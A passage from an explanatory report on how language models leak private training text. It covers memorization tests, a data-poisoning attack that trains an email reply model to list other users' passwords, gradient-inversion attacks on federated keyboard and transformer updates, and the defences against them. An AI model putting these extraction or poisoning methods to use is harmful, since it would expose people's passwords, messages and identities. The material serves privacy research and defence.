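In *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (2021), Inan, Ramadan and colleagues at Microsoft looked for real sentences instead of planted ones. They considered a "tab attack," in which someone types the beginning of an email and then keeps pressing Tab to accept the top suggestion. To find out what this could reveal, they ran a model over its own training text, recorded every unbroken run of words that it predicted correctly, and kept only the runs that occurred in a single user's text.

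A small network with a 10,000-word vocabulary, trained on a month of Reddit posts (about 140 million sentences from 4.4 million users), reproduced 3,757 runs of tokens that each belonged to a single user. Of the 759 runs longer than nine tokens, 728 came from text that had been posted between 50 and 34,372 times, mostly by bots. One was a notice about removed posts that a bot had repeated 5,377 times. Removing duplicates before training would eliminate most of these long runs, and most of those that come from automated mail in an email product.

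A model trained only on news articles, not the Reddit posts, completed 159 of the single-user runs from general patterns of English, so some of the rest were not leaks. Inan and colleagues therefore also compared how predictable each run was to the trained model and to a model without access to that user's text. If a run is easy for both models to predict, its author has plausible deniability.

They repeated the experiment with a transformer, the type of network behind today's assistants. They fine-tuned the 82-million-weight model on 1.5 million posts from which they reported no repeated sentences. It reproduced 333,099 single-user runs, against 115,920 before fine-tuning. Most of these runs are trivial, because the model predicts fragments of words and is good at copying from earlier in a post. But many of the runs that the fine-tuned model predicted far more easily than the public one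 contained personal details that could identify the author. A model that builds words from fragments can spell out an unusual surname or a phone number, which a keyboard limited to 10,000 common words can't do.

The test supplies the exact words that came before each run, which a stranger would rarely know, but it doesn't search for secrets that other prompts would reveal. A product can also withhold low-confidence suggestions, as Smart Compose does, but a model may be very confident about a passage it has memorized.

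### Asking Smart Reply for passwords

Smart Reply features read an incoming message and suggest a few short replies, usually three. An outsider can send a message and look at the suggestions but can't prompt the model directly, because the software marks the end of the message before the model starts to write. In *Combing for Credentials*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) got around this restriction by having the attacker contribute to the training data.

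An attacker opens two email accounts and sends messages between them. One message reads "Give me all passwords", and the reply is a list of made-up passwords, each after the word "password". If the provider trains on this exchange, the model learns to answer that message with a list of text that followed the word "password" in its training data, which may include other people's passwords. The attacker then sends the same message, or slight variations on it, and reads the suggested replies.

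The researchers tested this attack on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, fine-tuned on 100,000 message-and-reply pairs from Reddit to generate replies. They planted 100 fake secrets of each type in other people's replies and added five poisoned pairs, 0.005% of the data. The secrets took forms that a standard filter for personal data lets through, such as the part of an email address before the @ sign. When each secret appeared ten times, 20 messages to the service recovered 37 of the 100 passwords, 22 of the email names and 17 complete logins. Without the poisoned pairs, the attack recovered no logins.

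When each secret appeared only once, the attack recovered nothing. This suggests that a password mentioned in a single email is fairly safe from this attack. It also indicates that GPT-2 had memorized the passwords recovered in the other tests, rather than guessing them. The experiment drew its passwords from a public list of common ones, which GPT-2 might have produced anyway, but if it had been guessing, some of the passwords planted once should have turned up too.

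Stopping training early, when performance on new text was best, reduced the number of email names recovered from 22 to 3, but the attack still recovered 22 passwords. With differentially private training, the attack recovered only a single password in two cases and otherwise failed. Jayaraman and colleagues also found that exposure poorly predicted which secrets the attack would recover, and those recovered often had low exposure scores. Exposure depends on a particular lead-in, whereas the poisoned model lists secrets regardless of the text that originally surrounded them.

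### Why a fixed list of replies is not enough

Google's original Smart Reply could not have printed a password in this way. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that only offers replies from a prepared list. Jayaraman and colleagues, who attacked only models that write their own replies, call the list approach safer, but its safety depends on how the company makes the list. Google started from a few million of the most frequent sentences in users' mail, anonymized, and let engineers see only statistics on sentences that many users had written. Scatter Lab, by contrast, filled Lee Luda's list with sentences from individual people's private chats.

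The list also restricts only what the product displays. Google trained the underlying neural network on real messages and replies, and Kannan and colleagues show that it can write its own answers. Anyone who obtained the network could prompt it without the list, and so could Google's customers if a later version of the product dropped the list to offer more natural replies.

### How far these results reach

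Only the Smart Compose and Spanish Gboard tests involved text that people had typed in private, and Google employees took part in both. Outside researchers can't repeat these tests because they don't have the messages. The two papers that attacked suggestion features used public Reddit posts, and Microsoft staff worked on both. The companies published unflattering results, including the 16-phone canaries and the stolen logins, but they chose which models to test and when.

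The products have since changed. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that Google requires differential privacy for every new federated language model in Gboard, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) adds that all of the keyboard's neural next-word models already had differential privacy guarantees. No comparable 2025 or 2026 audit of a deployed keyboard or email model has turned up, though one may exist.

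Larger models would need new tests. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports that large models trained by federated learning can still complete passages from other participants' text, and that training only a small adapter reduces this by a factor of up to ten. The older canary results are also hard to extrapolate because the timing of a canary mattered so much in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. For a keyboard that Google keeps retraining on recent typing, the text at greatest risk may be what people typed just before the last round of training.

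## Does keeping the text on the phone prevent leaks?

Federated learning sends the server a model update instead of the user's messages. Whether this protects the user depends on how much of the text someone could work out from the update. For a keyboard model, anyone with a single phone's update can find most of the words with one subtraction.

### Reading the words from one update

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, took the next-word model out of the Gboard app and tested what its updates reveal. The model has a vocabulary of 9,502 words. At each position in a sentence, it computes a score z for every word and turns the scores into probabilities:

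p(k) = e^z(k) / Σ e^z(j), summed over all words j

Each word's score includes a bias, a number that doesn't depend on the sentence. Raising a word's bias makes the model more likely to suggest that word in any sentence.

If the user types the word w, the loss at that position is −log p(w), which equals −z(w) + log Σ e^z(j). Its derivative with respect to a word's score is p(k) for every word k that the user didn't type there, and p(w) − 1 for the word they did. The bias feeds straight into the score, so its gradient is the sum of these terms over the whole text:

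gradient for the bias of k = (total of p(k) over all positions) − (number of times the user typed k)

For a word the user never typed, the second term is zero and the gradient is positive. For a typed word, the gradient is usually negative, because the model tends to underestimate how often the word occurs. Gradient descent moves each weight opposite to its gradient, so training raises the biases of typed words and lowers the rest. The attacker subtracts the old biases from the new ones and lists the words whose biases went up.

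Suliman and Leith demonstrate this with the sentence "learning online is not so private" and a learning rate of 0.001. Of the 9,502 biases, only the six for the words in that sentence moved in the direction that marks a typed word. The sizes of the changes also fit the formula. For example, the bias for "online" changed by 0.000994, which is the learning rate times 1 − 0.006, where 0.006 is the total probability the model had given that word.

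The paper's signs are reversed, however. Its table lists all six differences, new minus old, as negative, and the attack as printed collects the negative ones. Under the paper's training rule, these differences must be positive. The code most likely subtracted in the other order. The attack works with either order, but someone who followed the printed instructions would collect the words that the user didn't type.

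By the same formula, the attack misses a word if the user typed it less often than the model predicted. For example, if 250 short messages contain 1,000 words and the model gives "the" an average probability of 2%, the predicted count is 20. If the user typed "the" only 15 times, its gradient would be positive and it would not appear on the attacker's list. The attack therefore works best on words the model gave a low probability, which tend to be more revealing.

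Suliman and Leith tested the attack on collections of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 four-word messages from a public corpus of American texts. Recovery stayed high at every size, whether the simulated phone trained on the messages once or a thousand times. Training in mini-batches of 32 messages, which makes many small changes instead of one large one, did not affect recovery either. The main limit on recovery was the model's vocabulary. The model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, so the attack would not recover Ruth's card number but would recover a message about an illness written in common words. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* gives vocabularies of 10,000 to 30,000 words for the models that Google trained by 2023, so a larger share of what people type would be recoverable from those.

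### Putting the words in order

To put the recovered words in order, Suliman and Leith used the updated model, which had just trained on the messages and so tended to continue them as the user did. They gave it a start-of-sentence marker and one of the recovered words, set the probability of every word they hadn't recovered to zero, and repeatedly took the most likely next word until the sentence was complete. They did this starting from each recovered word, which produced far more sentences than the user had typed.

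To pick out the real ones, they compared each sentence's log-perplexity under the old model and the new one:

score = (old log-perplexity − new log-perplexity) / old log-perplexity

A sentence that the new model predicts well but the old model predicted badly was probably in the training text, while one that both predict well is probably just ordinary English. The attacker keeps the sentences whose prediction error fell by the largest proportion between the old model and the new one.

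Reconstructions improved as the phone trained for longer, from 50 passes over the messages to 100 and then 1,000. Real phones don't train that long; the procedure that Google's researchers published in 2023 makes a single pass over each phone's text. Suliman and Leith partly made up for the shorter training by adding a multiple of the difference between the old and new models to the new one, which exaggerates the update as a larger training step would. This sometimes produced good sentences after a single pass. Their evidence is therefore stronger for recovering words than whole messages.

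They also tested whether random noise would hide the words. Noise makes some untyped words look typed, but these false signals are mostly small, so an attacker can ignore any change below a threshold. With noise added at every training step, the attack still worked up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The training rule multiplies this noise by the learning rate of 0.001, so the model receives much less of it. Noise added once to the finished update was more effective at hiding the words. After a single training pass, the attack still worked at a standard deviation of 0.0001, a tenth of the change that typing a word once makes to its bias. Suliman and Leith call noise an ineffective defence unless it is large enough to damage the model, and that is true of the amounts researchers usually consider.

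### Who holds a single update?

The attack needs the model as it was before and after training on one person's text. In federated learning, the server sends the earlier version to the phone and can compute the later one from what the phone sends back. Suliman and Leith assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure correctly but examines whatever it receives.

Zhang and colleagues describe safeguards against this at Google. The server averages updates immediately in a service run by a separate team, and access requires more than one person's approval. Suliman and Leith worry that an update could be traced to a named person, because most of the data that Google's software sends from Android phones carries an identifier linked to the user's account. According to Zhang and colleagues, the token that proves a phone is genuine contains no device identifier, and the service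 discards network addresses before averaging. Users have to trust Google that these measures are in place.

Averaging the updates from many phones makes it much harder to learn what one person typed. The bias formula still works on the average, but it lists words that somebody in the group typed unusually often, without showing who. Google required at least 6,500 phones per round for one of its models, and an attacker could learn little about Ruth from a list drawn from that many people.

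### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without being able to read any one of them. Google researchers proposed a version for federated learning in 2016. In this version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose Ruth's, Ann's and Ben's phones need to send the numbers 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. Ruth and Ann share the secret 40, Ruth and Ben share 71, and Ann and Ben share 18.

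| Phone | What it computes | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 + 40 + 71 | 14 |
| Ann | 5 − 40 + 18 | 83 |
| Ben | 2 − 71 − 18 | 13 |

The server adds 14, 83 and 13 to get 110, which wraps around to 10, the correct total. It can't learn anything about Ruth's 3 from the 14 alone, because every value was equally possible. The real protocol does this for every weight and still works if some phones drop out partway. Each phone first caps its update and rounds it to whole numbers, because the arithmetic doesn't work on fractions.

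The server still learns the sum of the updates, and the guarantee holds only if the server and enough phones follow the protocol. The phones must also be sure that the keys they receive belong to other real phones. Suliman and Leith point out that the company running the server usually runs the key system too. A dishonest operator could surround Ruth's phone with fake ones, subtract their updates from the total and be left with hers. They also cite an attack in which the server sends different models to different phones and can then isolate individual updates.

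They go too far in concluding that secure aggregation offers no security benefit when one company controls both systems because users must trust that company anyway. With secure aggregation, an operator that behaves properly has no individual updates that a hacker, a rogue employee or a court could later obtain, and one that wants to cheat has to attack its own system. Google has also tested a version in which each phone adds a little noise before encrypting its update. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a further layer of protection "even against a malicious server". But each phone adds only a small share of the total noise, so an update that the operator managed to isolate would have much less protection than the sum.

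Published accounts disagreed about whether Gboard used secure aggregation. In 2022, six years after the technique was proposed, Suliman and Leith wrote that Gboard did not use it and that they knew of no real-world deployment. In June 2023 Zhang and colleagues reported that Google had launched it for a model of about 1,000 weights that decides when to correct a keystroke and, that month, for US English next-word prediction. They called the next-word model the first language model with both secure aggregation and differential privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports secure aggregation in two of more than twenty language models. Suliman and Leith and Zhang and colleagues may all have been right when they wrote. Zhang and colleagues explain that Google protected its finished models first and relied on access controls for the server.

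Google planned to extend the combination to more of Gboard's models during 2023, so these counts may be well out of date. At that time it presented trusted hardware only as a future possibility. Such hardware runs a program in a sealed part of a processor and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Phones could then check that the server was running the published aggregation code before sending anything, which would address Suliman and Leith's main objection.

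### Recovering text from larger models

The bias trick suits keyboard models, which predict the same words the user typed. Researchers have developed more general attacks on transformers, which some organisations jointly fine-tune on medical or legal text using federated learning. All but one of the attacks below assume an honest-but-curious server.

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) starts from a random guess at the text. It computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, compares it with the real one, and adjusts the guess to bring them closer. Since the result often has the right words in the wrong order, it also tries moving words around and uses GPT-2 to measure which version reads most naturally. On BERT, an older Google model, with updates from one sentence of roughly five to nine words, it scored 89.6 out of 100 for matching words and 51.9 for matching pairs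 of adjacent words. With updates from four sentences, the scores fell to 66.2 and 21.8.

*DAGER* (2024), an attack by Petrov and colleagues, replaces guessing with an exact test. A transformer represents each input token as a list of d numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. The gradient of a weight grid in the first attention layer has the form

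gradient = Zᵀ × (a matrix of error signals)

where the rows of Z are the embeddings of the user's tokens. Every column of the gradient is therefore a mixture of those embeddings. If the text has only two tokens and the space has three dimensions, all the columns lie in one flat plane, and the two true embeddings lie in it too. The embedding of any other word almost certainly points out of the plane. The attacker can check every word in the vocabulary this way and keep those that fit. The same test on the second layer then shows which words follow which, one token at a time.

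The test works as long as the update comes from fewer tokens than the model has dimensions. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 4,096. The table gives Petrov and colleagues' word-match scores for short sentences.

| Attack and model | 1 sentence | 8 sentences | 64 sentences | 128 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LAMP* on GPT-2 | 73.3 | 8.9 | not tested | not tested |
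| *DAGER* on GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| *DAGER* on Llama 2 | not tested | not tested | 99.9 | 99.5 |

A larger model reveals more text through its updates. Training for several passes on the phone before sending an update didn't prevent recovery, as *DAGER* still scored 95.4 on 16 film reviews after ten passes.

Longer texts soon exceed the limit on tokens, so *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would produce, and searches for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. In a test with a six-billion-weight model and 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, *SOMP* scored 76.4 and *DAGER* 31.6 on a measure that counts only words in the right order. *SOMP* still recovered meaningful text from 128 reviews at once, but that is far less than the text of 6,500 phones.

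Noise defeats *DAGER* easily, because a slightly distorted plane no longer contains the true embeddings. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) looks for embeddings close to the plane rather than exactly in it. In tests on 16-token passages, using Gemma 3 with four billion weights and noise of standard deviation 0.00001, *DAGER* scored zero and *TIGER* scored 97.4 on a single passage. With a hundred times more noise, *TIGER* scored 71.1 on one passage and 19.4 on eight. Kalikman and colleagues chose these noise levels because they left the model's accuracy almost intact. But in their measurements, accuracy held up until the noise was about ten times stronger than the higher level, so an operator could have added more noise than they tested.

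Most of these attacks assume that participants train all of the model's weights, but federated systems for large models usually train only adapters, as *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Adapters make reconstruction harder. *DAGER*, for example, requires the number of tokens to stay within the adapter's rank. Petrov and colleagues scored about 95 with a rank of 256, but *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the usual range as 1 to 64. A rank of 16 would limit the attack to about a dozen words.

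Sami and colleagues get around this with a malicious server. It sends the phone a model whose position encodings and adapter weights have been altered so that each column of the gradient reveals the token at one chosen position, and it uses several layers to recover more tokens than the rank allows. The altered model trains badly, but phones usually train overnight with nobody watching the results. Secure aggregation alone doesn't stop an operator from sending such a model.

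### Comparing two releases

Someone outside the company can also use the difference between two models, because each new version of a keyboard gives everyone who installs it another model to compare with the last. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, tested what such a person could learn about the text that the company added in between. For a phrase of several tokens, their differential score adds up how much the probability of each token rose:

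score = Σ [new p(token) − old p(token)], each given the tokens before it

A five-token phrase can score at most 5. Their program builds phrases one token at a time and keeps those with the highest scores.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on Reddit comments, then retrained it from scratch with posts from a newsgroup on Middle East politics added. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. The sentence occurred six times in the added posts and never in the Reddit comments. The same search using only the new model didn't rank it in the top 10,000. Without the starting word, the comparison also missed the sentence, but it found other phrases on the newsgroup's subject.

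The team also planted five-word canaries such as "nurses nervously trusted incompetent graduates". Phrases made of rare words left a strong signal even when they made up only one in a million training tokens, but phrases that began with common words needed many more copies. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues contrast this with the Smart Compose audit, where the search failed on a more frequent canary. The comparison is rough because Google's model was larger and trained on far more text.

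Mixing the private text with other new data did little to prevent leaks. When the company retrained from scratch, doubling the training data with unrelated comments left the canary's score almost unchanged. Continuing to train the old model on the new text caused more leakage than retraining from scratch. A further round of training on public data before release helped considerably, reducing one canary's score from 3.27 to 0.26. Showing an outsider only the few most likely words also helped, but a keyboard's model is stored on the phone, and the phone's owner can extract it, as Suliman and Leith did.

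Deleting someone's text can expose it. If Ruth asks a company to remove her messages and it retrains without them, the training data for the old and new models differ only by her text. Anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one and look for phrases that became less likely. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues didn't test deletion separately, but their retraining tests apply directly because the same two models can be compared in either direction. The risk is greatest when a new version removes only a few people's text.

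Secure aggregation doesn't help here, because it still lets the server see the sum of the phones' updates, and that sum produces the difference between two versions of the model. Engineers with access to each round's model can compare it with the previous one and see the combined effect of that round's phones. The number of other people in the round and any noise added during training protect Ruth from this comparison.

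## How much does a model tuned to one person's text remember?

For their 2018 paper, Carlini and colleagues ran the closest early test of a personal model, meaning one trained on a single person's text alone. They used real emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. The federal regulator that investigated the company had released several hundred thousand of its employees' emails, some of which contained social security and credit card numbers.

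### One model per Enron employee

The researchers removed attachments, quoted replies, automatic messages and company-wide announcements, then sorted the remaining emails by sender. For each employee who had sent at least one secret, they trained a separate character-by-character network on that person's mail (1.7 to 5.6 MB per person), stopping when the loss on unseen text was lowest. They then measured each secret's exposure, a score in bits for how far the model narrows the search for it, and tried to find the secret with their search program.

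In the table, the number of guesses follows from the exposure formula, with 10^9 possible social security numbers and 10^16 possible card numbers.

| Employee | Secret | Exposure | Guesses needed | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card | 52 | 2 | Yes |
| B | Social security | 13 | 120,000 | No |
| B | Social security | 16 | 15,000 | No |
| C | Social security | 10 | 980,000 | No |
| C | Social security | 22 | 240 | No |
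| D | Social security | 32 | 1 | Yes |
| F | Social security | 13 | 120,000 | No |
| F | Card | 36 | 150,000 | No |
| G | Card | 29 | 19 million | No |
| G | Card | 48 | 36 | Yes |

Singling out one sixteen-digit number takes 53.2 bits, compared with 29.9 for a nine-digit one. This is why F's card number stayed hidden at 36 bits of exposure, while D's social security number was recovered at 32. The two card numbers that were recovered had slightly less than 53 bits. This small shortfall isn't surprising, because exposure this high is estimated from a fitted curve, and a card's issuer digits and checksum leave fewer than 10^16 possible numbers.

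Three recoveries out of ten is a high rate for secrets that nobody planted. Some of the other seven weren't safe either, since anyone able to check guesses could quickly try all 240 candidates for C's second number. The search took at most a few hours on the researchers' own machines, but a remote attacker would need longer. The scores don't separate numbers an employee sent once from those sent every month, which is a limitation because repetition matters a great deal in almost every later experiment.

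### How much an adapter can hold

An operator building a personal assistant today would take a large model and train an adapter for each user, rather than train a small network from scratch. Adapters are small, but they may still be able to memorize private text.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can store in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowledge of language doesn't help predict it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 604. They increased the number of sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

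On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when the team trained every weight. On a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model, the smallest possible adapter (rank 1, about 550,000 weights) held 2.5 bits per weight and was still storing more when training ended. That is about 1.4 million bits, enough for some 26,000 card numbers and more than enough for Ruth's secrets.

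This is an upper limit, which the team reached by training on pure noise for tens of thousands of steps. Ordinary fine-tuning stores less, and how much it stores depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in the answers to an ordinary task. Fine-tuning on those answers stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced the secret and so was never rewarded for it. An assistant that adapted to Ruth's ratings of its replies would probably retain less of her text than one that trained on her messages.

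### Why the adapter studies disagree

Three sets of experiments on adapters seem to contradict each other.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying by models fine-tuned with adapters. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on scientific papers, making ten passes through data that contained up to 20 copies of each text. They then had each model write 1,000 passages without a prompt and checked them with a plagiarism detector. When they trained all the weights of the smallest model on 20 copies, more than half of the passages paraphrased the training text. With adapters, the rate stayed near zero for every model size and number of copies. They repeated the test on medical dialogues, using a looser measure of similarity in meaning. Fewer than five passages from an adapted Llama model with eight billion weights passed the usual threshold for close resemblance.

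*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* describes tests in which researchers mixed the medical records of 296 patients into medical training questions, with 30% of the records appearing ten times. They then gave each model the beginning of a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The result depended heavily on the adapter's rank, its narrow dimension. A three-billion-weight Llama model reproduced none of the repeated records at rank 4, 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64 and 49% at rank 256. It reproduced at most 0.7% of the records that appeared once. Accuracy on medical questions stayed between 51% and 54% throughout, so lowering the rank did little harm to it.

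In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) found that LoRA "did not prevent memorization". They made up names, paired each with a random ten-digit ID, and trained an adapter for a seven-billion-weight Llama model on 3,000 pairs for 20 passes. When they prompted the model with a name, it produced 9.79 of the ten digits on average.

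| Study | Training text | Rank | What the tester supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Scientific papers, medical dialogues | Mostly 16 | Nothing | Almost no copying |
| *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* | Medical records | 4 to 1,024 | The start of a record | 0 to 50% of repeated records |
| Segal and colleagues | Names with random IDs | 64 | The name | 9.79 of 10 digits |

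Repetition can't be the whole explanation. In their most extreme test, Wang and Li trained the model on each text 200 times, ten times as often as on the name-and-number pairs.

The prompt probably accounts for much of the gap, since a model that has memorized Ruth's card number may never output it without the right prompt. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover more.

Memorization also depends on the kind of text. A model can predict much of a scientific paper from its general knowledge of English and science, but it can reduce its loss on a random ID only by storing the digits. The examples in the name-and-number test were also at most 25 tokens long, so a good part of the training went into those digits. Segal and colleagues chose this length because adapters memorized too little to evaluate their defence when they packed the examples into long sequences. Their figure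 of 9.79 digits therefore shows how much an adapter can memorize in favourable conditions, and it is a poor guide to the typical rate.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. The researchers who used the medical records suggest that Wang and Li saw little copying because GPT-2 is small. But their own three-billion-weight model also copied almost nothing at rank 16, the rank Wang and Li mostly used, so the small adapter may explain the result just as well. The adapter's placement may also have contributed, since Wang and Li describe LoRA as adding weights to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Tan and colleagues found that adapters of equal size stored 1.5 times as much in the layers that process each token separately as in the attention layers, and over four times as much on Qwen2.5.

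Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned a Llama model on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects and used membership inference to test whether it had trained on a given report. Leakage depended on which attention matrices were tuned. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens count, and the value and output matrices carry information from those tokens. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.80 for a rank-1 adapter on the value matrices and 0.77 for one on the output matrices, but only 0.68 for one on the query or key matrices. An adapter on the query matrices with four times as many weights reached just 0.72. Savine notes that the value and output matrices also contribute most to performance, so an operator can't simply leave them untuned.

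In the same experiments, the membership score stopped rising at a rank of about 50, but exact copying of repeated medical records more than doubled between ranks 64 and 256. Membership inference detects much weaker memorization than copying does, which may be why its score levels off at a lower rank.

For someone like Ruth, the evidence suggests that ordinary prose is fairly safe in a low-rank adapter, but a number she often types after the same few words is not. However, none of these adapters was trained on one person's private messages. The closest test of that is still the Enron networks, which are a much older kind of model.

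### Recognizing whose text it was

A model that never recites anything can still reveal who wrote its training text. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, studied an attacker who has a few texts by a person and wants to know whether the model trained on that person's writing. The attacker's texts don't need to come from the training data. The attacker also needs a reference model that hasn't trained on the person's text, and the public model from which the fine-tuning started will do. The score is

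score = average over the texts x of log [ p_tuned(x) / p_reference(x) ]

A high score means that fine-tuning made this person's writing more predictable, so the person probably contributed.

Against a model with 125 million weights, the attack scored 0.88 for Enron senders, 0.66 for news articles (with each website as a "user") and 0.56 for Reddit commenters, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. With only one email per person, it still scored 0.73 on the Enron data. But these averages make the attack look stronger than it is. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders, it identified only 4.4% of the Enron senders in the training data. Allowing 5% false positives raised this to 28%.

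The mathematics predicts who is most at risk. In a simplified setting, Kandpal and colleagues prove that a person's expected score is at most

α · χ²(the person's writing, everyone else's)

where α is the person's share of the training data and χ² is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. People who contribute a lot of text, or unusual text, are therefore easier to detect. The Enron data had only 136 senders, and their emails contained names and signatures. Reddit had 5,194 users, whose comments resembled each other more.

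Further experiments confirmed both conditions. Adding the same ten-token phrase to every comment by a Reddit user raised the score from 0.56 to 0.65, so a distinctive email signature increases the risk. For artificial users of this kind in the news data, cutting each one's contribution from 100 documents to 5 lowered the score from 0.77 to almost chance level. Removing duplicates helped a little, but stopping training early did not, because on the news data the attack reached 95% of its final score after 5% of the fine-tuning.

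Kandpal and colleagues did not test a model tuned to one person's text. If an adapter file has Ruth's name on it, an attacker already knows whose text it was tuned on. Even without her name, someone who found the adapter could probably match it to Ruth with a few of her emails, because all of the tuning text is hers.

### Did the model remember, or did the prompt give it away?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that researchers have mistaken good guesses for memory. If a prompt mentions Jane Doe and the model answers with jane.doe@gmail.com, the model may never have seen the address. They measure how strongly a prompt hints at the target by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two share by the length of the target. If a prompt contains the fax number 5550142 and the target is the phone number 5550143,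 the first six of the seven digits match, so the score is 0.86.

The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion weights on names, email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. Prompted with the 100 tokens that preceded each item in the training data, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Hint scores averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When only prompts with a hint score below 0.5 were counted, the success rate dropped almost to zero. Given just a person's name, no model found the right email address in more than 0.06% of attempts, and about 80% of the successes were addresses at generic providers, mainly Gmail.

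The threshold alone is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues suggest, because a model may well have memorized an address that also happens to resemble its owner's name. Their comparison with unseen data is more convincing, because with strong hints the models also reconstructed addresses that were not in their training data.

The argument that a model may have guessed private details rather than memorized them is much weaker for fine-tuned models, which Luo and colleagues left out of their study. In the test by Segal and colleagues, the prompt contained a name and no digits, so it gave no hint of the ID. For names outside the training data, their fully fine-tuned model got an average of 0.12 digits right, which is what blind guessing would achieve. The Enron social security numbers and card numbers can't be guessed from a name either. Guessing is a more plausible explanation in the fine-tuning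 experiment by Noor and colleagues, which used email addresses and phone numbers. Even there, one model reproduced far more of the items that appeared twenty times than of those that appeared five times, and repeating an item doesn't make it easier to guess. Some suspicion is therefore reasonable when a model is reported to have leaked an email address, but mostly not when it leaked a random number.

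### Combining two models so that neither can give a secret away

Segal and colleagues also propose a defence. The operator splits the training text into two parts and tunes a separate model on each. A secret that appears in only one part will be familiar to only one of the models. For every next token, the software then combines their predictions in three steps:

1. It divides each probability by the model's typical probability, which is the geometric mean over the whole vocabulary. This gives relative probabilities, which a single spike distorts less.
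2. For each tuned model, it keeps the relative probabilities of the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most important difference. It replaces all the others with those of the original, untuned model.
3. For each token, it takes the lower of the two models' values, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one model has memorized the next digit of an ID and gives it a probability of 0.91, with 0.01 for each of the other nine digits. The other model was not trained on the ID and gives every digit 0.1. Taking the lower raw probability for each digit and rescaling would still give the secret digit 53%. With relative probabilities it gets 15%, close to the 10% chance of a random guess. The replacement in step 2 hides rare tokens further, because both models then give them nearly the same value.

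In the name-and-number test with adapters, this reduced the average number of digits recovered from 9.79 to 0.39. With full fine-tuning, the share of complete IDs recovered fell from 73% to below 0.1%, and next-token accuracy on other datasets did not fall. The team also proved limits on how much more likely the combined system can make a token than a comparable system that never trained on the secret would.

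The protection assumes that at least one of the two models never saw the secret, which is hard to ensure with personal text. If Ruth sent her card number in five messages, a random split would probably put it in both parts. Segal and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts in the same part, but leave that to future work. The defence also works only while people have to go through the operator's software, because anyone who copied the two tuned models could query each one separately.

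### When a personal model's memory harms its owner

Ruth may well want her own model to complete her address or account number. The risk starts when somebody else can query the model or read its weights.

Sharing an adapter is the most direct way to expose the text it was tuned on. Tan and colleagues note that people publish adapters on public sites and exchange them with others who have the same base model. An author who shared an adapter so that colleagues could write in the house style would also give them a file tuned on the author's drafts. The colleagues could prompt it without limit and compare its predictions with those of the untuned model. Segal and colleagues cite work in which membership inference using this comparison scored about 0.77 against LoRA adapters.

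When an operator hosts the adapters, its server has to load the right one each time a user logs in. If it loads the wrong one, a stranger gets suggestions from Ruth's model, much as SwiftKey users saw other people's data after the sync error. Deleting a message from Ruth's mailbox also doesn't change an adapter already trained on it, or any backup of that adapter.

In one kind of merging, an operator adds an adapter's weights permanently to the base model, so that no separate file remains. Anyone who has the original base model can still recover the adapter's entire contribution by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones, which gives W′ − W = (α/r)BA.

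An operator may combine many people's adapters into one and serve it to all of them. The medical-record experiments included a version of this, in which three participants trained on separate data for five rounds and combined their changes after each round. Adapters reduced copying there but did not end it, so any participant could have prompted the combined model for text about the others' patients.

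## What does differential privacy guarantee, and to whom?

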